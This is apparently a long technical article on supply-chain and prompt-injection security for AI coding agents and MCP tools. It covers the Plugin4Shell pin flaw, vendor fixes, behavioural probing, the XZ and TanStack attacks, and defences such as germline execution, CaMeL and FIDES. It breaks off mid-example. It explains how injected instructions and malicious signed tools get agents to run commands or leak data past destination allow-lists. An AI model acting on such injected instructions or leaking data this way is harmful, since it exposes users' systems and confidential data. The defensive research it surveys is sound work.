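A plugin marketplace is a catalogue that lists where the client can fetch each plugin, often from a Git repository. The catalogue can pin a plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character identifier for one exact snapshot of the repository. On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI had not enforced these pins. The four coding agents requested the pinned snapshot but never checked which snapshot they had received.

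Git also has branches, which are named lines of development, and a branch's name can look exactly like a commit hash. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that if a name matches both a branch and a snapshot, Git chooses the branch. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make the agent install different code and still report a clean installation of the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a different form of the flaw. It fetched the correct snapshot, then looked it up under a temporary name that a branch could also have.

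The swap spreads through automatic updates, which make the attack zero-click. When the marketplace approves a newer version of a plugin and moves the pin, Claude Code and Codex fetch that version in the background by default. The same faulty lookup runs again, so the attacker's code can reach people who installed the plugin long ago. The attacker must wait for the marketplace to move the pin, but could probably cause this by submitting a harmless update for review.

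The attacker also has to control the plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking it over. For the branch-name form of the attack, the repository must be on a host that allows branches named like hashes. Help Net Security reports that GitHub rejects such names, while Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers accept them. The form that affects Gemini CLI does not depend on such names, so GitHub's rule does not protect Gemini CLI users.

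AIR has evidence that attackers can meet the first condition. In one experiment, it published a malicious skill that spread to more than 26,000 agents. In its later SkillJacking research, it reported that 925 skills already in use had been hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. These figures show that repository takeovers are a realistic threat, but neither they nor AIR's headline figure of "millions of agents" measure exposure to Plugin4Shell, which for three of the four agents also depends on the host.

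AIR also has a commercial interest here. It sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and states in its report that customers using them were not affected. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is true only under a definition narrow enough to exclude MCPoison. AIR's technical finding is better supported than its marketing. AIR had working demonstrations against all four agents, two vendors changed their products, and OpenAI named the missing check in its public list of changes.

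### How the four vendors responded

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told the vendors in June. The fix is a short check in the client. After fetching a plugin, the client confirms that the snapshot in the folder matches the pin, and stops if it doesn't. The client has to do this because a marketplace has no access to what each user's computer has fetched.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's report with the vendors' own pages on 27 September, ten days after publication.

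| Agent | When AIR published | On 27 September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 | The release notes did not mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | The list of changes included a check on plugin commits |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix | No sign of a fix in the list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google had moved consumer users to another product |

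Anthropic released its fixed version on 16 June and confirmed the fix to AIR the next day. The nine release notes covered matters such as scrolling and dropped connections, so a user deciding whether to update would have found no reason in them to hurry. AIR verified OpenAI's fix on 12 August. Digital Matters found no advisory from any of the four vendors and no CVE number, the public identifier that vulnerability scanners use to recognise a known flaw.

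IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's reply that its platform prevents people from creating branches or tags that imitate commit hashes. AIR answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. Both statements are correct, which suggests that Copilot users could install plugins only from GitHub as a temporary measure. AIR concedes that this restriction would weaken the branch-name attack, although it would also exclude hosts that Copilot officially supports.

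Google told AIR on 4 August that it had retired Gemini CLI and would not patch it, so existing installations remain vulnerable. Google advises users to move to Antigravity, which does not have the pinning system that the attack bypasses. Switching removes this flaw, but anyone who relied on pins will need another way to keep a plugin at its reviewed version.

### Whether Claude Code plugins have pins

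Benjamin Kapner of Red Hat wrote in August 2026 that updates to Claude Code's plugins have "no version pinning, no content hash", so anyone who repeats an installation gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment.

As a general statement, Kapner's warning conflicts with Anthropic's documentation, which says that the catalogue of its community marketplace pins every plugin to a specific commit. Pinning was already available in April, when ice-ice-bear's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace* (2026) recommended it for production use. But it is optional for people who run their own marketplaces, as Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial* notes. The warning therefore applies to plugins whose catalogue entries have no pin. Before the June fix, a pinned plugin could also run unreviewed code, because Claude Code did not verify the pin.

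A plugin's version number only determines when users get new code, so it is no substitute for checking that code again. Anthropic explains that if a plugin has a version number, users receive an update only when the number changes.

Kapner recommends that publishers mark each release with a tag (a readable name for a commit) and set rules that stop people from moving the tag to another commit. This helps if an attacker has stolen an ordinary contributor's account, but not if the attacker controls the whole repository and can switch the rules off. To guard against a repository takeover, a user needs a commit hash and a client that verifies it.

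### When the code is on someone else's server

All these checks require the client to have the tool's code. A client using a remote MCP server has only the tool definition, which can stay the same while the code behind it changes, as in Bhatt and colleagues' wallpaper example. The server's operator or an intruder can change that code without any review by the tool's users.

The changed code runs on the operator's machine, so it does not automatically give the attacker control of the user's machine. It can still return injected text, which is dangerous if the agent has a shell, or exploit a flaw in the client. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) describes such a flaw in the coding agent OpenCode: on Windows, a malicious remote server could run code on the developer's computer while OpenCode was logging in to the server. Anomaly, the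 company behind OpenCode, said malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model, but patched the flaw on 28 September.

The safest course is to run the server on the company's own machine from a pinned package. If the provider offers only a remote service, the client has to evaluate the tool by its behaviour.

### Testing identity by behaviour

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to recheck a tool before the agent uses it. When the organisation first approves the tool, ProbeID sends it a set of valid test requests, called probes, and stores the answers without details that change every time, such as timestamps. Later, before the agent uses the tool, ProbeID secretly picks some of the probes at random, sends them again and compares the new answers with the stored ones.

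Each comparison produces a distance between 0, for identical answers, and 1. ProbeID averages the distances for each tool and chooses the tool whose answers are closest to the stored ones. It chooses no tool if the closest is too far from the stored answers, or if two tools are about equally close. When an attacker has replaced the original tool at the same address, there is only one tool to test, and ProbeID accepts it only if its average distance is small enough.

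The paper also calculates how many probes are enough to choose the right tool from several. Let N be the number of tools, δ the acceptable chance of error, and γ the smallest gap between the average distance of any wrong tool and that of the right one. The number of probes, m, is sufficient if:

m > (2 / γ²) × ln(2N / δ)

With ten tools, a gap of 0.5 and a 5% chance of error, 48 probes are enough. With a hundred tools the number rises only to 67, so an attacker gains little by adding more copies. Shrinking the gap raises the number much more. If a malicious tool gives completely different answers to one probe in ten and correct answers to the rest, the gap is 0.1 and the formula gives about 1,200 probes. The formula also assumes that the right tool is among the candidates and that each answer is independent of the others. The answers may not be independent if a tool remembers earlier requests.

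The error rates depend heavily on the test. Both percentages in the table are shares of all checks. In the remaining checks, ProbeID declined to choose or accept a tool.

| Test | Chose or accepted a tool | Chose or accepted a wrong tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool among eight impostors, forced to choose | 100% | 4.4% |
| Same cases, stricter rule that allows no choice | 15.3% | 0% |
| Right tool present, changes visible to probes, 32 probes | 78.4% | 0% |
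| Right tool replaced, changes visible to probes, 32 probes | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Right tool replaced, changes invisible to probes | 100% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the rule that made no mistakes also declined to choose in about 85% of cases. Methods that chose by description did little better than guessing, which would be right one time in nine. The third and fourth rows cover eight tools with changes that at least one stored probe could reveal. For those tools, a test of whether the answers were identical rejected every replacement once it used 64 probes. The last row covers two tools that gave the stored answers to every probe but wrong answers to the agent's real requests, so more probes from the same set would not have helped.

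In a test with a working agent, ProbeID reduced the number of tasks affected by a rug pull from 15 of 16 to 9. The agent completed as many tasks with the check as without it, so no one would have noticed the problem from its success rate.

Chen and colleagues also repeatedly tested 59 real tools on 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven changed their answers although their version pins stayed the same, three of them after a reinstallation of the same version. These changes were not necessarily malicious, since a tool may look up live data and a reinstallation may bring in a newer version of some library. But the results confirm that an unchanged version number is poor evidence of unchanged behaviour, and they suggest that a behavioural check will raise false alarms.

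ProbeID's larger limitation is that it checks only a tool's answers. A tool that works correctly but also sends a copy of the user's data to a stranger will pass, and the malicious postmark-mcp release seems to have worked much like this. An attacker could also limit the harmful behaviour to one customer or one kind of document. Probing has side effects too, since testing an email tool may mean sending email. ProbeID is therefore most useful for remote tools that only look up or convert data. It cannot replace a hash when the client has the code.

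### Updating the converter

The office's converter runs locally, so the company can use hashes throughout. Suppose the converter's publisher releases a new version. The automatic updater is off, so the assistant keeps using the approved version while an employee downloads the new one to the disposable machine used for the first review.

The employee compares the new version's commit hash in the publisher's signed release notice with the commit that arrived, and stops if they differ. The client should do the same, and should never fall back to the latest available version when it can't obtain the pinned one. Falling back would keep the assistant running, but would let an attacker defeat the pin by making the approved version unavailable.

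The second review can be shorter than the first because most of the package will be the same. The reviewer compares the old and new source code and looks closely at new or updated libraries and anything that opens a network connection, starts a program or changes the tool definition. The employee then converts the sample documents again and compares the results with the earlier ones, which is a simple form of ProbeID's test. If they find no problems, the company records the new hashes and lets the client accept them.

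Each time the client loads the converter, it first hashes the installed files and compares the result with the recorded hash, because somebody may have altered the files since installation. An attacker who had once used the assistant's shell could do this without touching the publisher's repository. The files and the record should both be in a location that the assistant's account can read but not change. Otherwise, the attacker could replace both the converter and the recorded hash, or swap the files between the check and the start.

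A tool definition can change while the converter is running, since MCP allows a server to announce a new list of tools during a session. The client should compare each definition's hash with the approved hash before the model reads the definition, and again whenever the list changes. When the model requests a conversion, the client should confirm that the definition is still the approved one and that the request is going to the recorded provider. If a check fails, the client should refuse the call and leave a message for the staff, which means attachments that arrive overnight will wait until morning.

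These checks depend on the client enforcing them. An office that uses Claude Code should confirm that it has version 2.1.179 or later, and one that uses Codex should confirm that it has 0.146.0 or later. If the client doesn't verify pins, the employee can check the hash separately and install the converter from a local copy, if the client allows that. The company should also prevent users from changing a plugin's source. Rubinlake notes that Claude Code has central settings that restrict which marketplaces people may use, and GitHub says that users cannot repoint a Copilot plugin locally if their organisation's policy has pinned it.

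### The cost of delayed security patches

Holding updates for review also delays fixes. If the company reviews updates every two weeks, a release published at a random time will wait seven days on average and fourteen at most. The converter opens documents from strangers, so a known bug in one of its libraries could let an attacker in during that time. Attackers may start looking for the bug within hours, as the scan of Sysdig's decoy server suggests.

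The company can reduce the delay by giving security fixes a separate, faster review. An employee would examine only what has changed, on the day the fix arrives. If nobody can do so, the company can turn off the converter, or just the affected file type, until somebody is available. Updates labeled "security fix" should still be reviewed, because an attacker who has taken over the publisher's account can use the same label.

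A faster review for announced fixes misses the unannounced ones. Anthropic's notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 left out the pin check, and OpenCode's patch came without a CVE number or advisory, so an ordinary scanner would not have flagged it. The company therefore needs a maximum waiting time for every update, whatever its notes contain. Client updates should have a shorter limit than plugin updates, because the client enforces all the pins and the company already relies on the client's vendor.

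A company with nobody to review updates can either install them at once and trust the publisher's account, or wait a fixed number of days in the hope that other users will notice a malicious release first. Waiting adds little risk for a tool that handles only the company's own files. The case for updating quickly is stronger for a converter that opens attachments from strangers, especially if the company has limited what the converter can reach.

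## What a verified tool can still do

Suppose that every check so far has passed. The converter's files match the recorded hash, its definition is the approved one, and the request is going to the right provider. The company then knows that the converter hasn't changed since the review. To conclude that the converter is safe to run, the company also has to assume that:

- the publisher is honest
- nobody else has used the publisher's signing key or interfered with its build system
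- the review found any hidden behaviour
- the review covered the converter's dependencies as well as its own code
- the assistant calls its tools only for purposes the user would accept

Each of these assumptions has failed in a real attack or a published demonstration.

### The XZ backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools for Linux. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). In early 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan released two versions that contained a backdoor. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the backdoor let an attacker run commands on a vulnerable server through SSH, the usual method of remote login, without logging in. This was zero-click remote code execution, because nobody at the server's end had to do anything.

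Jia Tan gained authority over the project by contributing to it, not by breaking into the publisher's account. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) traces how the attacker joined a code review in November 2021, contributed ordinary work, argued for adding maintainers and gradually took over much of the project's management. The attacker published a first release in December 2022 and added the first backdoor code 13 months later. Only eight of the attacker's commits (recorded changes to the code) were malicious.

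The signatures on the backdoored releases were genuine. XZ's main developer, Larhzu (2024), states in *XZ backdoor* that Jia Tan created and signed both release archives. Björn Persson pointed out on a Fedora mailing list that Fedora's XZ package had carried Jia Tan's public key since May 2023. A check against that key would have accepted the releases and correctly attributed them to Jia Tan.

A review of the source could also easily have missed the backdoor. Most of it was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files, but the script that activated it was only in the release archives. The SSH server didn't use XZ directly. Some Linux distributions had modified the server to work with systemd, which manages a computer's services, and a systemd library depended on XZ. A review of only the SSH server's own code would therefore have found nothing wrong.

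In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes finding the backdoor while investigating why SSH logins had become slow, not while reviewing XZ. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. When he found it, the backdoored versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux distributions. A faster backdoor might have spread much further before anyone noticed.

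### Valid signatures from a compromised build

An honest publisher can also sign malicious code. In the attack on SolarWinds, intruders changed the company's build system so it added a malicious file to updates of its Orion software. SolarWinds then signed those updates with its real certificate. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) notes that no signature check at installation can detect this.

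A build attestation records how a package was made, but this isn't always enough protection, as an attack on TanStack, a publisher of open-source tools for web applications, showed. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that on 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, a public registry, in six minutes.

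SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how the packages got valid attestations. SLSA is a framework that grades the security of build systems in levels. The attack had three stages:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated process ran the proposed code with the main repository's privileges, although nobody had accepted the change.
2. That code planted files in a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse. TanStack's release process then loaded them.
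3. During the release, the planted code copied the temporary credential that identified the build to the signing service. The attacker used the credential to sign and publish the packages.

The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release process and the expected build system, so they would have passed the checks the office made on its converter. Reading the named source revision would not have revealed the malicious code, which entered during the build.

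According to SLSA, a build system that meets its Level 3 would have stopped this route, because Level 3 requires that no build can alter another's cache or reach the signing credentials. npm's attestations meet only Level 2. A company should therefore ask a publisher whether it supplies attestations and which level its build system meets.

It would also have helped if someone else had independently rebuilt the package from the same source on separate machines and compared the results. If the build normally produces identical files, a poisoned package will differ from the rebuilt one. But a rebuild can't expose malicious code in the source itself. *Kettle* (2026), which proposes running builds inside protected hardware, acknowledges the same limit in its approach.

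### What code scanning can find

Language models can read far more code than a human reviewer, so they might find backdoors that people miss. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on XZ. A model summarised the differences between the compiled code of a clean version and a backdoored one, and a model then used the summaries to judge whether the update was malicious. GPT-5 identified the backdoor. The smaller GPT-5 mini classified the update as harmless when using its own summaries, but as malicious when using GPT-5's.

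This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers already knew which version was bad, and the models may have learned about the backdoor from public accounts in their training data. Testing a single malicious update also doesn't show how often the method would flag harmless ones.

In a harder test, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026, *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*) wrote and signed 52 tool releases that did their advertised job but also contained hidden code. After the researchers disguised the code, a static scan, which reads code without running it, flagged only one release. A honey test, which runs a tool on decoy data and watches for leaks, flagged 28 of the 52 with three calls to each tool.

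The honey test missed releases whose hidden code stayed dormant at first or waited for a particular marker in a document. More test calls might have caught some of these, but a tester doesn't know which trigger an attacker chose.

One of the releases differed from the clean version only in an updated dependency. The publisher's signature covered this compromised library along with the rest of the release. A reviewer who compared only the publisher's own code would have seen little more than a new version number.

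### A genuine tool and an injected instruction

Even if the first four assumptions all hold, an attacker can still use the content the assistant reads. If a stranger's email leads the assistant to request a harmful command, the client will confirm that the shell tool's hash, definition and provider are correct, then run the command. LayerX's calendar attack likewise needed no change to either extension.

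Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that, conversely, an agent can choose the right tool for the right reason and still run malicious code inside it. A defender therefore has to secure both the decision to call a tool and the tool itself.

### A signed tool that leaks to an allowed destination

One response to hidden code is to restrict where a tool can send data. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic does this for MCP tools by using the operating system to enforce a list of permitted destinations. Aun and colleagues tested it with a tool that used an online service to read text in scanned documents.

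The test session had six calls. The agent summarised confidential personnel and board documents, sent an invoice to the text-reading service and posted a press release on a public blog. The service had permission to receive invoices, but not the other confidential documents. The tool had a valid signature and did its job, but its hidden code saved text from the earlier calls and added that text to the request that carried the invoice.

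The confidential text reached the service in all three trials under each of MCPGuard's seven configurations. In the strongest configuration, MCPGuard did stop a different tool from contacting an unlisted server. Three trials is a small number, but the hidden code does the same thing each time, so more trials would probably give the same result. The researchers don't consider this a bug in MCPGuard, which controls where a tool may connect but not what each request contains.

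An attacker could benefit from such a leak by controlling the permitted service, or by using a permitted destination that anyone can read, such as the blog. Aun and colleagues also had a language model generate variants of a malicious note-reading tool, and kept 91 that worked. A list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 that contacted the attacker's own server, but none of the 20 that leaked through a permitted destination.

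### How germline execution works

Aun and colleagues propose a defence called germline execution, which controls the data a tool receives instead of trying to find hidden code. The organisation running the agent puts labels on its data, such as "finance" or "HR", and decides which labels each destination may receive. An item x may go to a destination d only if:

ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d)

Here ℓ(x) is the set of labels on the item, and c(d) is the set of labels the destination may receive. A service cleared only for "finance" may receive an invoice labelled "finance" but not a salary sheet labelled "HR".

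Suppose that the agent calls a tool with both documents. The agent may receive both, while the text-reading service may receive only the invoice. The call then proceeds as follows:

1. When the tool was installed, the client checked its signature and started it in a confined process called the germline. This process has loaded the tool's code but never receives user data.
2. For the new call, a planner reads the documents' labels and the destinations that the tool declared in advance. It doesn't read the documents. It finds that the service and the agent may receive different things, so the call needs two copies of the tool.
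3. A trusted program called the broker checks that the germline has no way to pass data between copies. If it does, the broker refuses to run the tool.
4. The broker makes the first copy from the germline and gives it the invoice. The salary sheet appears only as a name with no contents. The broker delivers this copy's request to the service, records the request and the reply, and then destroys the copy.
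5. The broker makes a second copy and gives it both documents. It never delivers this copy's requests to the service. If a request matches the one recorded from the first copy, the second copy gets the recorded reply. If not, the broker records the difference and returns a placeholder.
6. The second copy returns its result to the agent, with labels showing which kinds of data went into it. The broker then destroys this copy too.

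The hidden code runs in both copies, but only the first can reach the service and only the second has the salary sheet. Destroying the copies also removes anything the tool kept in memory for a later call. A legitimate tool that needs to keep data between calls must store it through the broker, which keeps the labels attached.

Declaring destinations in advance closes a less obvious leak. If the broker made a separate copy only when the tool tried to contact a destination, hidden code could reveal one bit of a secret per call by choosing whether to make contact. In a test of that design, the destination recovered all 64 bits of a secret in 64 calls. With declared destinations, it received no information about the secret.

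The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, the requests a destination receives depend only on:

- the public details of the call
- the contents of items the destination may receive
- stored data that it may receive
- a clock and random seed that the broker sets without reading the documents
- earlier replies that the copy may receive

The contents of the salary sheet are not on the list, so changing them can't change what the service receives. This holds for any code inside the tool, including code that encrypts or disguises what it sends. The proof assumes that the operating system and broker work correctly and that the organisation has labelled its data properly. It does not cover information sent through timing, such as a delay before a request.

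### What the tests measured

The main tests ran 51 attack cases three times each, for 153 runs in total. The researchers put unique marker strings in the protected data and checked whether any reached a destination that shouldn't receive them. They compared germline execution with four weaker defences and an ablation (a version with one part removed).

| Protection | Runs with a detected leak | Share |
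|---|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned publisher key | 114 | 74.5% |
| The same, with labels on tools' results | 108 | 70.6% |
| The same, with limits on files and destinations | 51 | 33.3% |
| The same, with a fresh process for every call | 15 | 9.8% |
| Ablation: one copy per call, holding all the data | 9 | 5.9% |
| Germline execution | 0 | 0% |

The figures show which protections helped against these attacks, but they don't measure how often real tools leak. The same team designed the defence and wrote the attacks, and its detector could recognise the markers only in certain encodings. If the proof's assumptions hold, it is therefore a better reason than the zero result to expect the method to work against other disguises.

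A call that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which was 2 to 28 times faster than starting a fresh process. Calls that needed more copies took longer, and one that needed three took 97 milliseconds. In a session of 33 harmless calls, 31 needed one copy and two needed two. The researchers also made 780 calls to four unmodified MCP servers, and the results matched those of the unprotected servers apart from the current time. The delay would hardly matter to an assistant that checks its mail every 15 minutes. Labelling the data and setting the rules for each destination would probably be a bigger burden for the office.

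These results concern disclosure, meaning data reaching someone who shouldn't have it. They do not show that germline execution prevents remote code execution, because the hidden code still runs in every copy. Aun and colleagues exclude other kinds of harm from their claims. For example, a tool could send a permitted service a command to delete something without disclosing any protected data. The copies also run with restricted access to files and the network, but this is ordinary sandboxing, and the tests measure only leaks, not other damage hidden code could do.

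Germline execution would help with one risk from the office's converter. Hidden code could copy part of one customer's contract into the converted text of another customer's order, and the assistant might then quote it in a reply. If the company labelled documents by customer, the label would follow the copied text, and a rule on outgoing mail could stop the reply. But the converter could still insert an instruction telling the assistant to run a shell command. The guarantee wouldn't cover this, because the instruction needn't contain any confidential data.

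### Intent-to-Execution Integrity

Behavioural conformity would rule out much more than leaks. Qu and colleagues make it one part of a broader standard, which they call Intent-to-Execution Integrity. They compare an agent to a compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into instructions for a machine. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the code, and a secure agent should preserve the user's intention in the same way. This requires four properties:

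- Instruction Integrity means that every action comes from an instruction by an authenticated user, and not from injected text.
- Data Flow Integrity means that data goes only where the rules allow it to go.
- Judgment Integrity means that irrelevant material planted in a document doesn't change the agent's decisions about it.
- Tool Integrity means that a tool has no hidden effects beyond its declared interface and documented behaviour.

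(Their Tool Integrity corresponds to what earlier sections call behavioural conformity, not to tool integrity.)

They argue that these four properties are enough by dividing an agent's work into three stages, which are reasoning, preparing a tool call and executing it. Judgment Integrity protects the reasoning, Instruction Integrity and Data Flow Integrity protect the preparation of the call, and Tool Integrity protects its execution. If the three stages cover everything an agent does and all four properties hold, an attacker cannot corrupt any stage.

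The researchers assessed 11 existing defences against this standard and found that none fully met it. Six were designed for agents in general and did not address Tool Integrity because they assumed that tools were trustworthy. The other five were designed for OpenClaw and gave partial protection through measures such as sandboxes and scans. This is a position paper, so the researchers rated the defences by judging their designs, not by attacking working systems.

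Aun and colleagues showed that a malicious tool can leak private data even under CaMeL, a design that Qu and colleagues rate as fully enforcing Instruction Integrity and Data Flow Integrity. The tool kept a private email from one call and returned it in the next, where CaMeL labelled it public and allowed it to go to an untrusted recipient. The attack worked only because the researchers had listed the tool as having no side effects, a declaration that CaMeL accepts without checking.

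Qu and colleagues present their standard as an ideal against which to measure defences, even if no practical system can satisfy all four properties. Deciding what a tool has declared is a harder problem. A converter described only as turning a document into text can have few hidden effects without violating that description. A shell tool is described as running commands, so even a harmful command matches its description. Tool Integrity therefore does little to make a shell safe, and its safety depends mostly on the other properties.

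### ToolGuardian

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) try to check how a tool behaves in practice. Their system reads the tool's description, records the requests the tool makes to the operating system, runs it with simulated outside services and analyses its source code. The system then turns this evidence into simple facts, such as "this tool can access the network", and applies written security rules to them. One rule might reject any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network.

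The rules can reject a tool or admit it freely, with a warning or with restrictions. Because the rules are explicit, a reviewer can see which one led to a decision. If a tool passes, a second set of rules checks each call against the current task. For example, network access may be reasonable for a weather lookup but not straight after the agent has read private files.

The researchers tested the admission rules on eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions that kept the original descriptions. One malicious version was a PDF converter that sent documents' contents to an outsider.

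| Evidence, added in stages | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Harmless tools restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Plus operating system requests | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Plus simulated runs | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Plus source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The third stage gave the best overall result, with 88% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of malicious tools the rules rejected with the share of rejections that were correct. Both scores count a restricted tool as admitted, so they understate the burden on users. No harmless tool was admitted without restrictions at any stage.

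Checking source code exposed one more malicious tool, but also made two harmless tools look dangerous. One was a terminal controller that could run programs and capture the screen. It needed those abilities to work, but a malicious terminal controller would have them too. Simulated runs, by contrast, can miss malicious code that doesn't run during the test.

The rules for individual calls classified all 20 test scenarios correctly. Ravindran and Deochake say that they designed the scenarios alongside the rules, so the perfect score mainly shows that the rules worked as intended. In one scenario, a harmless database tool read records and a harmless project-management tool then updated an outside service. The system blocked the combination because it could send the records out. The researchers also tested a simpler version of their rules written as ordinary code. Without its checks on combinations,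 that version missed four of the eight multi-step scenarios.

Sixteen tools are too few to estimate error rates for a whole registry. The office could still use the method to check the converter for abilities its description leaves out, but someone would have to write the rules and decide which exceptions to allow.

### What signatures still achieve

Defenders of signatures can still argue that signing is worthwhile despite these failures. An attacker who could otherwise replace a download or imitate a publisher has to steal a key, compromise a build or become a trusted maintainer, which the XZ attacker spent more than two years doing. Attestations also help against impostor packages because, according to SLSA, an attacker can't obtain one that names a repository they don't control.

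Requiring a second signature can make an attack harder still. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* argues that if SolarWinds' customers had also required signatures from independent parties with their own build systems, the attackers would have had to compromise several systems at once. The extra signatures help only if each party builds or checks the software separately, because signing the same poisoned file unchecked adds no protection.

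After the XZ attack, signatures also let Larhzu separate the releases he had signed from those Jia Tan had signed, which gave investigators a clear list of releases to examine. A signature identifies a key, not necessarily a person, but that is enough to stop trusting the key. Germline execution can add evidence about what a tool did. When the two copies' requests differ, the broker can rerun the tool to find out whether the protected data caused the difference. If it did, the broker can produce a record that names the exact release, and anyone with the release and the data can repeat the test. A call that needs only one copy produces no such record, because there is nothing to compare.

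Security Boulevard's *The TanStack Breach and the Fragility of Trusted Code* (2026) reports that TanStack marked its malicious versions as unsafe within the hour and later removed them with npm's help. An office that reviewed updates every two weeks would probably have avoided them. That schedule would not have been enough for XZ, because Freund reported the backdoor 34 days after the first backdoored release.

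A withdrawal also doesn't remove copies already installed. When a publisher withdraws a release, the office can quickly check whether it has a bad copy by comparing its recorded versions and hashes with the published list. If it does, removing the tool isn't enough. The TanStack packages stole passwords and access keys, so anyone who had installed them also had to replace every credential the packages could have reached.

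## Limiting what the agent may execute

Filters miss some injections, and a tool with a valid signature can still contain malicious code. A defender therefore has to plan for cases where the model follows an attacker's instruction or a harmful program is already running. The damage then depends on which tools the agent has, which calls the client will execute, and what the operating system lets the resulting programs access.

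### Taking execution tools away

The simplest limit is to withhold tools that can run code from any agent that reads outside content. An injected request for a shell command then fails even if the model follows it. The client has to enforce this limit, because omitting the shell from the model's tool list isn't enough if the client still runs calls to it. Tools that write files or change settings may also have to be removed, since they can run code indirectly.

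Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested a milder version on the AgentDojo tasks in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Before each task, a model removed the tools that the task didn't seem to need. Successful injections fell from 152 to 20. Some probably remained because the tools a task needs can also be enough for the attack. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill must keep its payment tool, which an attacker could also use.

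Another option is to have one agent read outside content and give only a second agent shell access. This fails if the first agent can pass free text to the second. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an injection stored in a database that reaches both the agent querying the database and the agent coordinating the work.

Coding agents can't give up execution altogether, because running tests is part of their job. They need limits on how they use their tools.

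### Fixed rules on calls and arguments

The client can check every tool call against rules before carrying it out. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a design in which the model proposes an action from a fixed list, an ordinary program checks whether the rules allow it, and a trusted component turns an allowed action into a tool call. An attacker's text can change what the model proposes but not how the program applies the rules.

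Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that the guarantee is narrow. If the program works correctly and every call passes through it, a forbidden action never runs, but an agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful message.

Rules work well when a tool has few legitimate uses. A tool for moving files, for example, can refuse any path outside one folder. Shell commands are much harder to restrict, because many different command lines can have the same effect and an approved command may be able to start others, as `find` and `sed` did in IBM's tests.

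Joos and Pradel (2026) adapted AgentSpec, a set of handwritten rules, to a coding agent and tested it in *AgentBouncer*. One rule blocked every use of Python. This stopped many attacks, but it also prevented the agent from running its own tests and scripts, and about a quarter of harmless tool calls failed. Malicious tools still succeeded in 89.41% of cases because the rules checked the call, which looked ordinary.

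Some rules concern the order of events. For example, a company might let an agent disconnect a computer from the network only after somebody has approved it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks such rules against the agent's whole plan before any tool runs. In one test, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified check of individual calls caught one. This gap was expected because the researchers chose rules that a call-by-call check can't easily express. Checking the plan first also avoids stopping a task after some of its actions have taken effect.

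*NOMOS* (2026) presents a system that compiles an organisation's written policies into checks on tool calls. The checks don't use a language model while the agent works, so an attacker can't use injected text to persuade a model to approve a call. A mistake in the written policy would still end up in the checks.

### Tracking where data came from

The same call can be safe or harmful depending on what led to it. Sending a report to an address the user typed is normal, but sending it to an address found in a stranger's email may be data theft. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, explains that "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone." Information-flow control therefore attaches labels to data and checks them before each call.

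Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, use two kinds of label in their system, FIDES. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from a mixture of the two is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only the people on both lists may read a summary of the two:

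{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Two basic rules use these labels. The first allows an action with real consequences only if the decision to take it and all its arguments are trusted, though operators can relax this for particular arguments, such as the body of a message. The second allows information to go out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

These rules block far too much when applied to an ordinary agent. Once the model reads one email from a stranger, that email may influence everything it does afterwards, so the whole conversation becomes untrusted. FIDES and Google DeepMind's 2025 design CaMeL avoid this by keeping the email away from the model that chooses the actions.

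### One message through CaMeL and FIDES

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the newest email and send the summary to the sales manager. The email is from a stranger and contains a question about a delivery, an instruction to run a setup command first, and a claim that the sales manager has a new address.

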